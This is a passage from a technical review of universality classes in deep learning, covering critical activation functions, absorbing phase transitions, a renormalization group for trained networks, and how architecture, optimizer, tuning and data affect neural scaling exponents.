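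Some activation functions have no critical setting. The sigmoid has the same S shape as tanh but runs from 0 to 1, and criticality would require a bias variance of −4, but a variance can't be negative. Subtracting 1/2 turns the sigmoid into a rescaled tanh, which does have a critical setting. A constant shift can therefore determine whether a deep network of this kind can carry a signal.

GELU and SWISH are smooth approximations of ReLU. The GELU fixed point attracts K from above and repels it from below, while the SWISH fixed point does the reverse. In practice, both differ only slightly from ReLU. The coefficient that pulls K toward the GELU fixed point is only 0.00014, so to leading order a hundred layers reduce a deviation of 1 by about 1.4 percent. A network would need thousands of layers to show clearly that GELU and ReLU belong to different classes.

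Roberts and colleagues judge GELU and SWISH inferior to ReLU and recommend tanh when a smooth activation function is wanted. GPT-2 nevertheless uses GELU, and Llama 2 uses a variant of SWISH. Transformers also have normalization layers and residual connections around each block, which are other ways to keep signals from vanishing or exploding. Simon and colleagues observe that theory plays little role in everyday deep learning practice.

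### Finite width

Real layers have finite width, so their preactivations are not exactly Gaussian. These departures grow with depth, whereas in the central limit theorem they shrink with every round. Roberts and colleagues measure them with a normalized fourth-order statistic, which at large depth is about 5ℓ/n for ReLU and (2/3)ℓ/n for tanh, where ℓ is the depth and n is the width. For a network 1,000 neurons wide and 20 layers deep, that gives 0.1 for ReLU and 0.013 for tanh. The statistic is proportional to ℓ/n in both classes, and because the departure from the Gaussian limit grows with depth, it is a relevant detail.

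When the weights scale in this way, their distribution becomes irrelevant in the infinite-width limit. But in the same limit, the neurons in a layer stop influencing one another, and gradient-based training no longer changes the network's internal representations, so the network can't learn new features.

### Two inputs and an absorbing state

Physicists call a state absorbing if a system can enter it but never leave. In an epidemic, the state with no infected people is absorbing. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (Tamai, Okubo and colleagues, 2023) finds the same structure in a network that receives two different inputs. If the two signals coincide at one layer, they coincide at every later layer, because each layer treats them identically.

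Their order parameter ρ is one minus the correlation between the two signals. With small weights ρ decays to zero, so a deep network gives nearly the same output for every input. With large weights, even similar inputs end up with unrelated signals. For tanh, with biases of standard deviation 0.3, the transition occurs when σ, the square root of C_W, reaches about 1.396. (This differs from the critical value of 1 above because Tamai and colleagues tune only the difference between inputs, so they find a whole curve of critical settings.) Close to the transition, in an infinitely wide network,

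dρ/dℓ = γ(σ − σ_c)ρ − κρ²

where σ_c is the critical value and γ and κ are constants that depend on the activation function. Above the transition ρ settles at (γ/κ)(σ − σ_c), so the order parameter grows with exponent 1. Exactly at the transition it falls as 1/(κℓ). These are the exponents of the mean-field class of absorbing transitions. Terms in ρ³ and beyond become negligible as ρ gets small, which is why most details of the activation function drop out.

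Tamai and colleagues calculate the scaling constants γ and κ from the shape of each activation function, without fitting them to the curves of ρ against depth. When they rescale the curves with these values, those for tanh and several other smooth functions collapse onto a single curve in all but the early layers. Because the derivation both gives the constants and explains why the curves agree, these functions form a universality class in the physicists' full sense.

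ReLU belongs to a different universality class. Its kink at zero replaces ρ² with ρ^(3/2) in the equation, so ρ falls as 1/(κℓ)². For two inputs that start out unrelated, a hundred critical layers reduce ρ to about 0.04 with tanh and 0.004 with ReLU. Leaky versions of ReLU, which give negative numbers a small slope instead of zero, keep the exponent but change κ. A slope of 0.27 halves κ.

Tamai and colleagues studied how infinitely wide critical networks train and found that the outcome depends on the coefficient κ times the total depth. Training is slow if this product is too small, and the network gives nearly the same output for every new input if it is too large. A network with half the κ should therefore be about twice as deep.

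A network's architecture can also determine its universality class. In a convolutional network, which programmers often use for images, each neuron receives signals only from a small neighborhood of the previous layer, and each layer holds several copies of the image, called channels. The mean-field exponents still hold when there are infinitely many channels. Tamai and colleagues argue that with few channels, random fluctuations proportional to √ρ become relevant and move the network into the directed percolation class. Directed percolation models a fluid seeping through porous rock in one direction and is physicists' standard example of an absorbing transition.

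As with magnets, the exponents depend on the dimension. At the transition, a tenfold increase in depth reduces ρ to 10 percent of its value in the mean-field class. In the directed percolation class, the same increase reduces ρ to 69 percent of its value for one-dimensional inputs and about 35 percent for two-dimensional inputs.

Nobody has derived the directed percolation exponents from the equations of a convolutional network, so the evidence here is numerical. Tamai and colleagues averaged a million runs of a one-dimensional network with 400 positions and ten channels, took the exponents from the physics literature, and chose the critical weight scale that made the curves collapse. The rescaled curves collapsed reasonably well but were tilted, though less so in two dimensions. They attribute the tilt to the fact that two signals in a real network almost never coincide exactly. All the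 networks in this comparison were untrained.

### Avalanches in random networks

*Tuning Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (Ghavasieh, 2025) examines fluctuations for a single input. In a layer of N neurons, the average of φ² differs randomly from its expected value by an amount proportional to 1/√N. The signal variance q therefore varies randomly from layer to layer. An avalanche is a run of layers in which q stays above a threshold.

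Near zero, the square of the activation function expands as c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + …. If the c₁ term dominates the noise, the noise grows as √q, and the theory predicts exponents of 3/2 for avalanche sizes and 2 for durations, as in mean-field directed percolation. If c₁ is zero, the noise is proportional to q, and the avalanches resemble excursions of a random walk, with exponents of 4/3 for sizes and 3/2 for durations.

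The square of tanh expands as x² − (2/3)x⁴ + …, with no linear term, so tanh should belong to the random-walk class. Earlier simulations of whole tanh networks gave exponents of 1.33 and 1.53, close to this prediction. These exponents also roughly satisfy the relation that Touboul and Destexhe's noncritical network violated. They imply that average size grows as duration to the power 1.61, and the simulations gave 1.58.

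The case for the directed percolation class is weaker. For a smooth activation function, c₁ equals 2φ(0)φ′(0), so it vanishes when φ(0) = 0, which is required for a signal of exactly zero to be an absorbing state. To get around this, Ghavasieh built a toy function whose square starts as 10⁻²⁰ + 0.001x + x². But that expression is negative for x slightly below zero, and the square of a real number cannot be negative. Ghavasieh also simulated only the recursion for q, not full networks, over 200 million steps with N = 1,000. These tests confirm the theory of the recursion but do not show that a usable activation function can reach the directed percolation class.

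### A renormalization group for trained networks

Peraza Coppola and colleagues study networks after training. They begin with an infinitely wide network trained on P examples with random noise of strength κ. (This κ is unrelated to the one in the previous calculation.) The noise makes the trained network's output a random function. In the wide limit, this function is a Gaussian process, meaning its values at any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution.

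The kernel of such a network describes how similar its outputs are for any two inputs before training. It can be broken down into modes, which are patterns over the data, ranked by how strongly random networks express them. The calculation assumes that the strength of mode k falls as a power law:

λ_k = k^(−1−α)

After training, the network reproduces a fraction λ_k/(λ_k + κ/P) of mode k in the target function. Strong modes come out almost perfectly and weak ones hardly at all. The fraction is one-half at the learnability cutoff:

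k_P = (P/κ)^(1/(1+α))

With α = 1 and P/κ = 100, the cutoff is at mode 10. The network learns 80 percent of mode 5, half of mode 10 and 20 percent of mode 20. Using a hundred times as much data raises P/κ to 10,000 and moves the cutoff to mode 100.

The unlearnable modes above the cutoff correspond to small-scale detail. Peraza Coppola and colleagues remove them from the top down, averaging over each in turn. In a Gaussian process the modes are independent, so removing one doesn't affect the others. After removing the upper half of the modes, they rescale by doubling the label k of each remaining mode, so that the modes cover the original range again, and adjusting the size of the outputs, so that the kernel term keeps its form. For α = 1, this makes P/κ four times as large. The ratio grows under this procedure much as the distance from the critical temperature does in a magnet.

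To see whether other details matter, they add a perturbation proportional to the fourth power of the network's error. Such quartic terms appear when the width is finite or when the loss differs from the squared error. These terms make the modes interact, so removing one changes P/κ for the rest.

Removing modes also makes the quartic term grow. In a magnet, this growth would make systems with different quartic terms behave differently at large scale. Here the procedure stops at the cutoff, because the target function largely determines the modes below it. More data moves the cutoff up toward the starting point, so the quartic term has fewer rounds in which to grow. In the simplest case, where the target's power law matches the kernel's in a particular way, ten times the data makes the quartic term ten times weaker at the cutoff. With enough data, networks with different quartic terms all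 approach the Gaussian process, which is the fixed point. Physicists call this pattern asymptotic freedom in the theory of the strong nuclear force.

The approach can be very slow. In the main numerical example, α is 0.2, and the slowest-falling part of the loss declines as P^(−1/6). The slowest correction from the quartic term declines as P^(−1/3), so relative to the loss it shrinks only as P^(−1/6), and reducing its relative size tenfold takes a million times as much data. While the correction remains significant, the loss curves with and without the quartic term have different slopes, and a researcher who fitted them would probably conclude that the two networks belong to different classes. Peraza Coppola and colleagues warn that the deviations may be significant for any realistic amount of data.

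### Scaling intervals and the missing notion of scale

In a magnet, each kind of perturbation grows or shrinks by a single power of the block size, called its scaling dimension. The quartic term in this network theory has no single power because it pairs each mode with itself, and modes are discrete. Rescaling stretches the axis of modes, but the pairing stays one mode wide. The contribution grows by the full power when the pairing acts on the average error, which varies smoothly from mode to mode, but loses one power when the pairing acts on the random fluctuation of a single mode.

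Peraza Coppola and colleagues therefore assign the term a scaling interval, a range of powers that covers every contribution. For α = 1 in the simplest case, the interval runs from 3 to 4, so removing half the modes multiplies the effect by 8 to 16. A perturbation is relevant if its interval is entirely positive and irrelevant if it is entirely negative. If the interval includes zero, the method does not determine whether the perturbation is relevant.

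They tested the theory by simulating noisy training. Its predictions for the error in each mode were more accurate than those of the plain Gaussian process, with the largest deviations near the cutoff. They also compared systems trained on 1,000 and 500 examples. With the same settings, the smaller system had larger normalized errors. When they used the renormalization equations to choose a new noise level and quartic term for it, its errors matched those of the larger system in the modes both could represent.

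The calculation depends on a choice of scale. Physicists studying magnets do not have to make this choice, because the size of a block of spins is a distance, which means the same thing in every magnet. In the network, scale is the rank of a mode, which depends on the kernel and therefore on both the architecture and the data. Peraza Coppola and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning lacks "a precise, let alone a canonical" notion of scale, or an agreed way to coarse-grain. In the classes of activation functions, for example, depth serves as the scale instead.

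The procedure shows that the quartic term fades as data increases, but α does not, and the exponents of the loss depend on α. Two architectures whose kernels have different values of α would therefore generally scale differently, however much data they received.

Besides power-law data and weak nonlinearity, the theory assumes strong regularization, a heavy penalty that keeps the network from fitting its training examples too closely. Under this approximation, the error on training data equals the error on new data, but practical networks can fit their training examples much better than new ones. Peraza Coppola and colleagues leave a quantitative comparison with real networks to future work.

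### Pruning and heavy-tailed weights

Two other lines of research apply the language of universality classes to practical trained networks, but with less theoretical support. One concerns pruning, which removes weights that a network doesn't need. *Transferability of Winning Lottery Tickets in Neural Network Differential Equation Solvers (2023)* describes iterative magnitude pruning as repeatedly training a network and deleting the weights closest to zero. The remaining sparse networks, called winning tickets, can often be trained to perform nearly as well as the original, and sometimes they also work on other tasks.

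*Universality of Winning Tickets* (Redman, Chen and colleagues, 2021) treats each round of pruning as a renormalization step in the network's flow through its parameter space. It proposes that winning tickets transfer between tasks whose flows share the same properties. The flows of ResNet-50, an image classifier, had common properties when its tickets were transferable, and BERT, a language model, showed signs of being near a fixed point. Transfer between ResNets of different sizes was harder because the flows of small models were more uniform than those of large ones. Similar flows suggest a shared universality class, but they do not establish shared exponents or a common scaling function.

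The other line of work comes from Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney, who examined the weight matrices of trained networks. They multiplied each matrix by its transpose, fitted a power law to the largest eigenvalues of the result, and used the exponent to assign the layer to a heavy-tailed class. The classes come from the theory of random matrices with independent entries, where the tail of the entries determines the tail of the eigenvalues. But the individual weights of trained networks are usually not heavy-tailed. Martin and Mahoney attribute the heavy tail of the eigenvalues to correlations that build up among the weights during training, and they use random matrices with heavy-tailed entries to model these correlated matrices. A fitted exponent can therefore summarize a layer, but it is not evidence that the layer shares a fixed point with others in its class.

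## Whether scaling exponents stay the same when the architecture changes

Liu and Gore propose that language models share their scaling exponents. If so, a new architecture or training method should change only the coefficients. To test this, researchers train a series of networks of increasing size and training budget for each architecture, then compare how fast the losses fall. Among language models, the exponents they find differ by a few percent at most, which is close to the smallest difference such experiments can detect. In one scientific task, the exponents differ almost threefold.

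### What a small difference is worth

Suppose architectures A and B have the same irreducible loss and reach the same loss at a compute budget C₀. Beyond that point the reducible loss falls with exponent 0.150 for A and 0.155 for B. When A spends a budget C, B can match it with a smaller budget C′ that satisfies

(C′/C₀)^0.155 = (C/C₀)^0.150

The compute multiplier of B over A is C/C′, which works out to

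(C/C₀)^(1 − 0.150/0.155) ≈ (C/C₀)^0.032

The multiplier is about 1.16 at a hundred times C₀ and 1.68 at ten million times C₀. If the exponents were equal, the power would be zero and the multiplier would be constant. An experimenter can therefore check whether they are equal by plotting the multiplier against compute, without fitting a power law. If the line is flat, the architectures differ only in their coefficients, but if it rises, they differ in their exponents or perhaps in their irreducible loss.

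In the same example, if the reducible loss is 1 at C₀, then at 100 times the compute it is 0.501 for A and 0.490 for B. Recent experiments cover a hundredfold range of compute, so they have to measure the loss precisely enough to detect a difference of 0.011.

### Where the common view came from

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, describe a common view that, at large enough scales, the choice of architecture only multiplies the loss by a constant factor. They trace this view to experiments by Hestness and colleagues in 2017, and as far back as Ahmad and Tesauro in 1988. For language models, the best-known support came from Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, who found that a transformer's loss depended mainly on its number of weights and hardly at all on the split between depth and width. In machine translation, Bansal and colleagues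 found in 2022 that the exponent for data stayed stable under several changes, including changes of architecture.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested a bigger change than stretching or flattening a transformer. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older architecture that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory of fixed size. The transformers had the larger exponent for model size because they made better use of long contexts, so the paper people cite for the common view also contains a counterexample. Tay and colleagues later compared ten architectures under matched training. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) reports that their curves depended on the architecture and that the rankings changed. Two loss curves with the same exponent and the same irreducible loss never cross, so if the ranking by loss changes with scale, the architectures must differ in at least one of these.

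### Eight ladders of transformers

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, by Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, is the most careful test so far for language models. All eight architectures are variations on a transformer with three stacks of layers: an opening stack that takes in the text, a core that the network may run more than once, and a final stack that produces the output. The boundary operator normalizes the signal as it leaves one stack and adds back the output of the opening stack. Some of the networks also grow during training, switching from two passes through the core to four. In the version with separate weights for each pass, the new passes start as copies of the trained core.

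The ladders run from about 10^18 to 10^20 arithmetic operations, and their standard transformers have 120 million to 1.8 billion weights. Chen and colleagues tuned each architecture separately, first choosing its basic settings at a small size, then its ratio of tokens to weights, the point at which the network grew, if it did, and a rule for lowering the learning rate in larger networks. They then measured each variant's compute multiplier over the standard transformer.

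| Change to the standard transformer | Multiplier at 10^18 operations | Multiplier at 10^20 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Extra depth | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Boundary operator | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Boundary operator and extra depth | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Boundary operator, extra depth and growth during training | 1.30 | 1.55 |

Extra depth alone gives a small gain that does not change with scale, as the common view predicts. Sharing one set of weights among all passes through the core also has a nearly constant effect. Without growth, the version with separate weights is ahead by a factor of 1.08 at the smallest scale and 1.06 at the largest. The boundary operator's advantage, however, rises with scale from 12 to 25 percent, although the operator does not change the number of weights, and growth adds a further increase.

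The fitted exponents are 0.1113 for the standard transformer and 0.1168 for the network that grows with separate weights. By the formula above, that gap should raise the multiplier by a factor of 1.24 over a hundredfold increase in compute. The measured rise, from 1.30 to 1.55, is a factor of 1.19, which is about as close as one could expect. Both exponents were slightly lower on a second collection of web text, at 0.1095 and 0.1146, but the gap between the architectures was almost the same.

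To check the forecast, Chen and colleagues trained one growing network with 7.4 billion weights, using about eight times the largest budget in the fit. Its loss was 0.03 below the prediction. They estimate a multiplier of 1.8 at that budget and project 2.7 at 10^25 operations, which they describe as the budget of a modern pretraining run. But they trained no standard transformer at the growing network's budget, so the 1.8 comes from comparing a real network with an extrapolated curve. The 2.7 relies on extending both curves to a budget about 8,000 times larger still.

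The rising multipliers also depend on how the networks get larger. In the main ladders, width and depth increase together. When Chen and colleagues held the depth at 11 layers and increased only the width, the boundary operator still helped, but by a constant factor. In another test, they took a network that runs its core twice and enlarged only the core, keeping the opening and closing stacks at a fixed size. At the largest budgets, the network's multiplier fell below 1, meaning the standard transformer had overtaken it.

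A scaling exponent therefore depends on both the architecture and the rule for enlarging it, much as a magnet's exponents depend on whether it grows in two dimensions or three. Physicists know in advance that dimension matters, but nobody had identified the ratio of core to outer layers as a relevant detail for networks.

Other, less controlled comparisons also suggest that scaling exponents depend on architecture. Chen and colleagues cite scaling laws by Krajewski and colleagues, which predict that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over ordinary transformers grows with the budget. Wang describes a mixture-of-experts model that runs its middle layers twice and improves faster with compute than a matched model without the loop. The two models also differed in width, number of experts and attention settings, so the experiment cannot isolate the loop's effect.

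At larger scales, researchers often have only one pair of networks to compare. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three-quarters of the attention layers in a transformer with 7 billion weights. Attention layers look back directly at earlier tokens, while the recurrent layers that replaced them keep a running summary. The hybrid was trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. It matched the transformer's loss on web text with 35 percent fewer tokens, and matched its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49 percent fewer. Those savings correspond to multipliers of 1.54 and 1.96. The multiplier therefore depends on the measure used, and a single pair of networks can't show whether either multiplier would grow with scale.

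### Networks with built-in symmetry

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found much larger differences in a task from chemistry. Their networks receive the positions and types of the atoms in a molecule and predict its energy and the force on each atom. Rotating the molecule should leave its energy the same, and the forces should rotate with it. An equivariant network builds this rule into its operations, while an unconstrained one must learn it from examples.

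Four kinds of network were trained on up to 34 million examples, with a single pass through the data. In all four, each atom repeatedly exchanges messages with its neighbors, but the networks differ in how much geometric information the messages carry.

| Network | Treatment of rotations | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data | Exponent for compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNN | none built in | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.142 |
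| EGNN | vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.173 |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.255 |
| eSEN | higher-order geometric quantities | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.403 |

A tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 28 percent for the unconstrained MPNN and 60 percent for eSEN. eSEN's multiplier, the ratio of the compute the MPNN needs to the compute eSEN needs for the same loss, grows by a factor of about 4.4 with each tenfold increase in the MPNN's compute. In the transformer ladders, a hundredfold increase in compute raised the largest multiplier by a factor of only 1.19.

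Two further experiments make it more plausible that the built-in geometry is responsible for the change in exponent. In eSEN, raising the maximum order of the geometric quantities from 2 to 4 increased the exponent. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried to teach the unconstrained network the rotation rule by training it on each molecule plus five rotated copies. This multiplied the compute by six and shifted the loss curve sideways without changing its slope, so only the coefficient changed, not the exponent.

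The confidence intervals on these exponents are probably too narrow. For EGNN, a direct fit to the best loss at each compute budget gives a compute exponent of 0.173, with an interval of 0.169 to 0.178. Deriving it from the separate exponents for model size and data gives 0.195, with an interval of 0.188 to 0.204. The intervals do not overlap, although both describe the same networks. The tuning was also uneven. Three of the architectures had their learning rates and batch sizes tuned at about one million weights, but eSEN, which had the steepest scaling, took too much compute to tune and used settings from earlier papers. Network size was also limited to what fit on one graphics processor.

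None of these problems looks big enough to produce a threefold difference in the exponent, but the result may not carry over to every geometric task. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh note that Brehmer and colleagues found a larger exponent for model size in the unconstrained networks on a different task.

Symmetry plays a different role in this result than in magnets, where it is one of the few properties that determine the universality class. A magnet's symmetry belongs to the physical system whose behavior the exponent describes. Here the molecules have the same symmetry in every experiment, and what varies is how much of that symmetry is built into the network. The result does show that four architectures can follow clean power laws on the same task and data set with four different exponents. It does not directly contradict Liu and Gore, whose proposed class covers language models.

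### Optimizers

If design details do not affect the exponent, the choice of optimizer should not affect it either. Most comparisons are between AdamW and Muon, which appeared in 2024. AdamW adjusts the step size of each weight separately. Muon treats a matrix of weights as a unit and makes its update equally strong in every direction the matrix can act on. Muon therefore gives more of each step to directions that AdamW would learn slowly.

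Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, studied how the optimizer affects scaling exponents in a simplified network. Its first layer has fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output weights, so the problem is a linear regression. They varied the number of output weights from 25 to 5,000 and fitted exponents to the five largest sizes. With data whose statistics roughly resemble those of language, ordinary gradient descent gave an exponent of 0.12 ± 0.07. The natural gradient, which fully corrects for the unequal strength of different directions, gave 0.31 ± 0.02. A stand-in for Muon also gave 0.31, and a stand-in for AdamW gave 0.16.

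The gap depended on how unequal the strengths of the directions in the data were. When they were closer to equal, gradient descent reached an exponent of 0.30 and the natural gradient 0.35. When they were very unequal, the exponent for gradient descent fell almost to zero.

Ramani and Jain stopped gradient descent after 2,000 steps at every size but computed the natural-gradient solution directly, as if it had unlimited steps. In a linear regression, gradient descent would eventually approach a least-squares solution too, so the difference of 0.19 mixes the effect of the optimizer with the effect of stopping early. Ramani and Jain argue that the optimizer changes which patterns are left unlearned at each size. This is true at a fixed number of steps, but their experiment doesn't show whether the gap would remain if the number of steps increased with the network.

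The differences in exponent are smaller in language models. In *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026), the fitted compute exponents for AdamW, Muon and a modified Muon are all about 0.05. At a loss of 2.635, AdamW needs 1.55 times as much compute as Muon and 2.01 times as much as the modified version. This fits Liu and Gore's statement that Muon appears to give a constant-factor speedup. But with exponents this small, agreement to one significant figure is a loose test. A difference between 0.048 and 0.052 would raise the speedup by a factor of 1.43 over a hundredfold increase in compute, even though both exponents round to 0.05.

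Other experiments have found that Muon's advantage shrinks as models grow. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) fitted a separate scaling law to each optimizer, with one term for model size and one for data. Muon's exponent was larger than AdamW's for model size (0.186 against 0.156) but smaller for data (0.207 against 0.280). The two laws predict that AdamW will overtake Muon at 7 billion weights when models are trained on the usual 20 tokens per weight.

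Putting those numbers into the formulas gives a loss of 2.573 for Muon and 2.571 for AdamW. AdamW's predicted lead of about 0.002 is smaller than the typical errors of the fits, which are 0.003 and 0.005 even within the range of the data. The laws put Muon ahead by 0.016 at 1.2 billion weights, so they suggest that its advantage gets smaller, but they can't establish that AdamW overtakes it.

How a network is scaled up also matters for optimizers. Chen and colleagues found that Muon's gain over AdamW-style training stayed constant when only width increased, but shrank when width and depth increased together. They also cite earlier work in which Muon kept a 40 percent gain in compute efficiency across scales when researchers adjusted its settings correctly for size. Some of the shrinking in other studies could therefore come from poor tuning. If the shrinking is real, it counts against a shared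 exponent just as much as a growing gain would.

### Exponents that are shared by assumption

Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, appear at first to offer the strongest evidence for shared exponents. They trained two families of language models with 50 million to 1.5 billion weights, using five optimizers and between 30 and 200 tokens per weight, for more than 250 runs in all. They began by fitting a separate law to each optimizer:

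L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. For AdamW, α was 0.49 and β was 0.38; for Muon, they were 0.40 and 0.27. The fits were unstable, so these differences are weak evidence that the two optimizers belong to different classes. When Volkova and colleagues repeated the AdamW fit, leaving out one run at a time, the coefficient A averaged 4,966 with a standard deviation of 4,612. A larger A and a larger α nearly cancel over the range of sizes in the experiment, so very different pairs of values describe almost the same curve.

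Their remedy was to fit all five constants to AdamW and keep them for every other optimizer. Each new optimizer then gets only two adjustable factors:

L = A/(ρ_N N)^α + B/(ρ_D D)^β + E

A ρ_D of 2 means the optimizer does as well as AdamW would with twice the data. For Muon, ρ_N was close to 1 in both model families, while ρ_D was 2.08 in one and 1.41 in the other. On this account, Muon mainly makes better use of data, by an amount that depends on the architecture and the text.

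Volkova and colleagues then fitted both kinds of law to models with fewer than a billion weights and predicted the losses at 1.5 billion. The law with shared exponents cut the prediction error by more than half, which makes it the better tool for planning a training run. This does not show that the exponents are equal, because the procedure forced them to be. A law with two free constants can predict better than one with five simply because it fits less of the noise. Within the fitted range, the law with shared exponents describes Muon's losses worse, with an error 6 to 27 times that of the separate fit, depending on the model family.

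Their own theory also allows optimizers to change an exponent. For an idealized quadratic loss, they show that accelerated gradient descent has a larger exponent for training time than plain gradient descent. To reconcile this with their empirical law, they assume an additional conversion between the theoretical and measured losses, which turns the difference in exponents into a difference in ρ_D.

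### Why the fits are hard to settle

The trade-off between coefficient and exponent gets worse when the runs are badly chosen. If every network in a ladder trains on 20 tokens per weight, D is always 20N, and the terms for model size and data both become powers of N. The formula is then a sum of two power laws in one variable, and it is hard to tell which exponent belongs to data and which to size. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) compares such a design with one that varies the two quantities independently. On Wikipedia text, the same formula gives a coefficient A of 4.26 million with one design and 239 with the other.

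Leaving the irreducible loss out of a fit can make equal scaling exponents look different. Suppose two architectures both have an exponent of 0.15 and an irreducible loss of 1.7, but their reducible losses start at 1.50 and 1.35. Over a hundredfold increase in compute, the total loss falls from 3.20 to 2.45 for the weaker architecture and from 3.05 to 2.38 for the better one. A fit that sets the irreducible loss to zero gives exponents of 0.058 and 0.054, so the better architecture seems to scale worse.

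*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* sets the irreducible loss to zero, which matters for its optimizer comparison, where three fitted exponents are near 0.05. If the true irreducible loss is positive, equal fitted exponents would mean that the better optimizer has a slightly larger true exponent. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also use a value of about zero, but the error would work against their conclusion by making the equivariant networks' scaling curves look less steep than they are. When they let the value vary in a separate fit, it came out near zero for all four architectures.

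Setting the irreducible loss too high has the opposite effect and makes the better architecture's exponent look too large. Chen and colleagues fitted the irreducible loss to the standard transformer alone and used the same value for every variant. They report standard errors below 0.001 for the exponents, but those errors don't include uncertainty in the irreducible loss. Their multipliers are more trustworthy because they come from interpolating between measured losses. However, a multiplier would also rise if the boundary operator lowered the irreducible loss without changing the exponent. A hundredfold range of compute may be too narrow to distinguish a lower irreducible loss from a larger exponent.

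The assumed formula matters as well. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, trained ladders for two architectures, Qwen3.5 and OLMo3, at five budgets between 10^18 and 10^20 operations. They searched for the best learning rate and batch size at every combination of model size and budget. Then they fitted the usual sum of a term for model size and a term for data, and compared it with a version that raises the whole sum to a further power:

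L = E + (A/M^α + B/D^β)^γ

M is model size, measured in operations per training token. The fitted exponent γ was 0.51 for Qwen3.5 and 0.40 for OLMo3. Adding γ cut the average error from 0.48 to 0.13 percent for Qwen3.5 and from 0.62 to 0.11 percent for OLMo3. The plain sum, which lacks γ, was least accurate at the smallest and largest budgets, which have the most influence on the slope. In the new formula, the loss of a very large network falls with data as the power βγ, so β is a different quantity in the two formulas, and a table of exponents from several papers can mix them.

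The *ArchSpace* laws also show that a good forecast does not require a precisely known exponent. They predicted the loss to within 0.5 percent at budgets up to about ten times the largest in the fit. On a loss of 2.49, the largest error is 0.012, about the same as the difference in loss between exponents of 0.150 and 0.155 over a hundredfold range.

### Tuning

A poorly chosen learning rate raises a network's loss above what its architecture can reach. This penalty usually changes with network size, because the best settings do, so it can distort a comparison of exponents. A penalty that was the same at every size would have little effect on the comparison.

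Chen and colleagues tested this by training the boundary-operator network with the settings they had tuned for the standard transformer. At a depth of eight layers, the loss rose by only 0.0078. Across the whole ladder, though, the gain in the exponent disappeared, and the network beat the standard transformer only by a constant factor. Anyone who had run just this version of the experiment would have concluded that the boundary operator changes nothing but the coefficient. Earlier studies of similar modifications did not tune the training settings separately for each architecture, which Chen and colleagues suggest is why the effect went unnoticed.

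Wang and colleagues describe three ways to test a new architecture against an established one, in order of increasing effort. The first reuses the established architecture's model sizes, token counts, learning rates and batch sizes, and needs one run per compute budget. The second searches again for the best model size and token count, with four to six sizes at each budget. The third also repeats the search over learning rates and batch sizes, with a suggested grid of 16 combinations for every model size. They recommend reusing settings when the new architecture resembles the old one, which gives researchers a good reason to choose the first method. The boundary operator seems similar enough, since it barely changes the number of weights or the running time.

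Poor tuning can also make the measured exponents differ. In Chen and colleagues' series of models of increasing size, the best learning rate falls as roughly the 0.8 power of the number of weights for the standard transformer, and as the 0.6 power for the network with the boundary operator. A tenfold larger network should therefore use 16 percent of the original learning rate if it is a standard transformer, and 25 percent if it has the boundary operator. When Chen and colleagues used the same settings at all sizes, the standard transformer's performance dropped most, and the looped and growing networks appeared to gain on it faster than they really do.

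A fair comparison therefore requires tuning both architectures at several sizes, and the compute this takes limits the scale of the comparison. The largest runs in the best-controlled comparisons use about 10^20 operations, roughly 1/100,000 of the 10^25 that Chen and colleagues give for a modern pretraining run.

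## What sets the exponent, the data or the training mechanism

Comparing architectures on the same text can show that they share an exponent, but not where the exponent comes from. Two theories from 2026 derive it, and both describe the result as a universality class. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) calculate the exponent from the text itself. In their theory, many deep architectures trained on the same corpus share an exponent, which changes with the corpus. Liu and Gore trace the exponents to mechanisms inside the transformer, which should produce the same values for any ordinary text.

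For a corpus of Wikipedia articles, Cagnetta and colleagues predict an exponent of 0.14 for the amount of data, while Liu and Gore predict 1/3. Ten times as much text would remove 28 percent of the reducible loss under the first theory and 54 percent under the second. If the text sets the exponent, developers might raise it by choosing better text, but if the mechanism does, they would have to change how their networks learn or produce probabilities.

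### Dimension and spectra

Earlier theories also derived the exponent from the data. In 2020, Sharma and Kaplan modeled the data as points on a surface of dimension d. A network with N weights can divide that surface into roughly N patches, each about N^(−1/d) wide. If the network fits a linear function within each patch, its error is proportional to the square of the patch's width. The loss is the squared error, so it is proportional to the fourth power of the width and falls as N^(−4/d). A surface of dimension 8 gives an exponent of 0.5, and one of dimension 40 gives 0.1.

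Bahri and colleagues connected the exponent to the data's spectrum, the list of the strengths of its patterns. If the strength of pattern k falls as k^(−1−α), the loss falls with exponent α, so data with a flatter spectrum take longer to learn. They also found that the exponent is 1 for any data when a network is already much larger than its data set requires, because extra width then only averages out random fluctuations.

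Neither idea transfers easily to language models. Text consists of discrete tokens, which don't lie on any obvious surface. The spectral calculations mostly assume fixed features, but a language model learns its features during training.

### From the statistics of text to an exponent

Cagnetta and colleagues start from two properties of a corpus. One is how much a longer context helps. Let H_n be the conditional entropy of the next token given the previous n, which is the lowest average loss any model could reach with that much context. Longer contexts lower it toward a limit, and the theory assumes that they do so as a power law:

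H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

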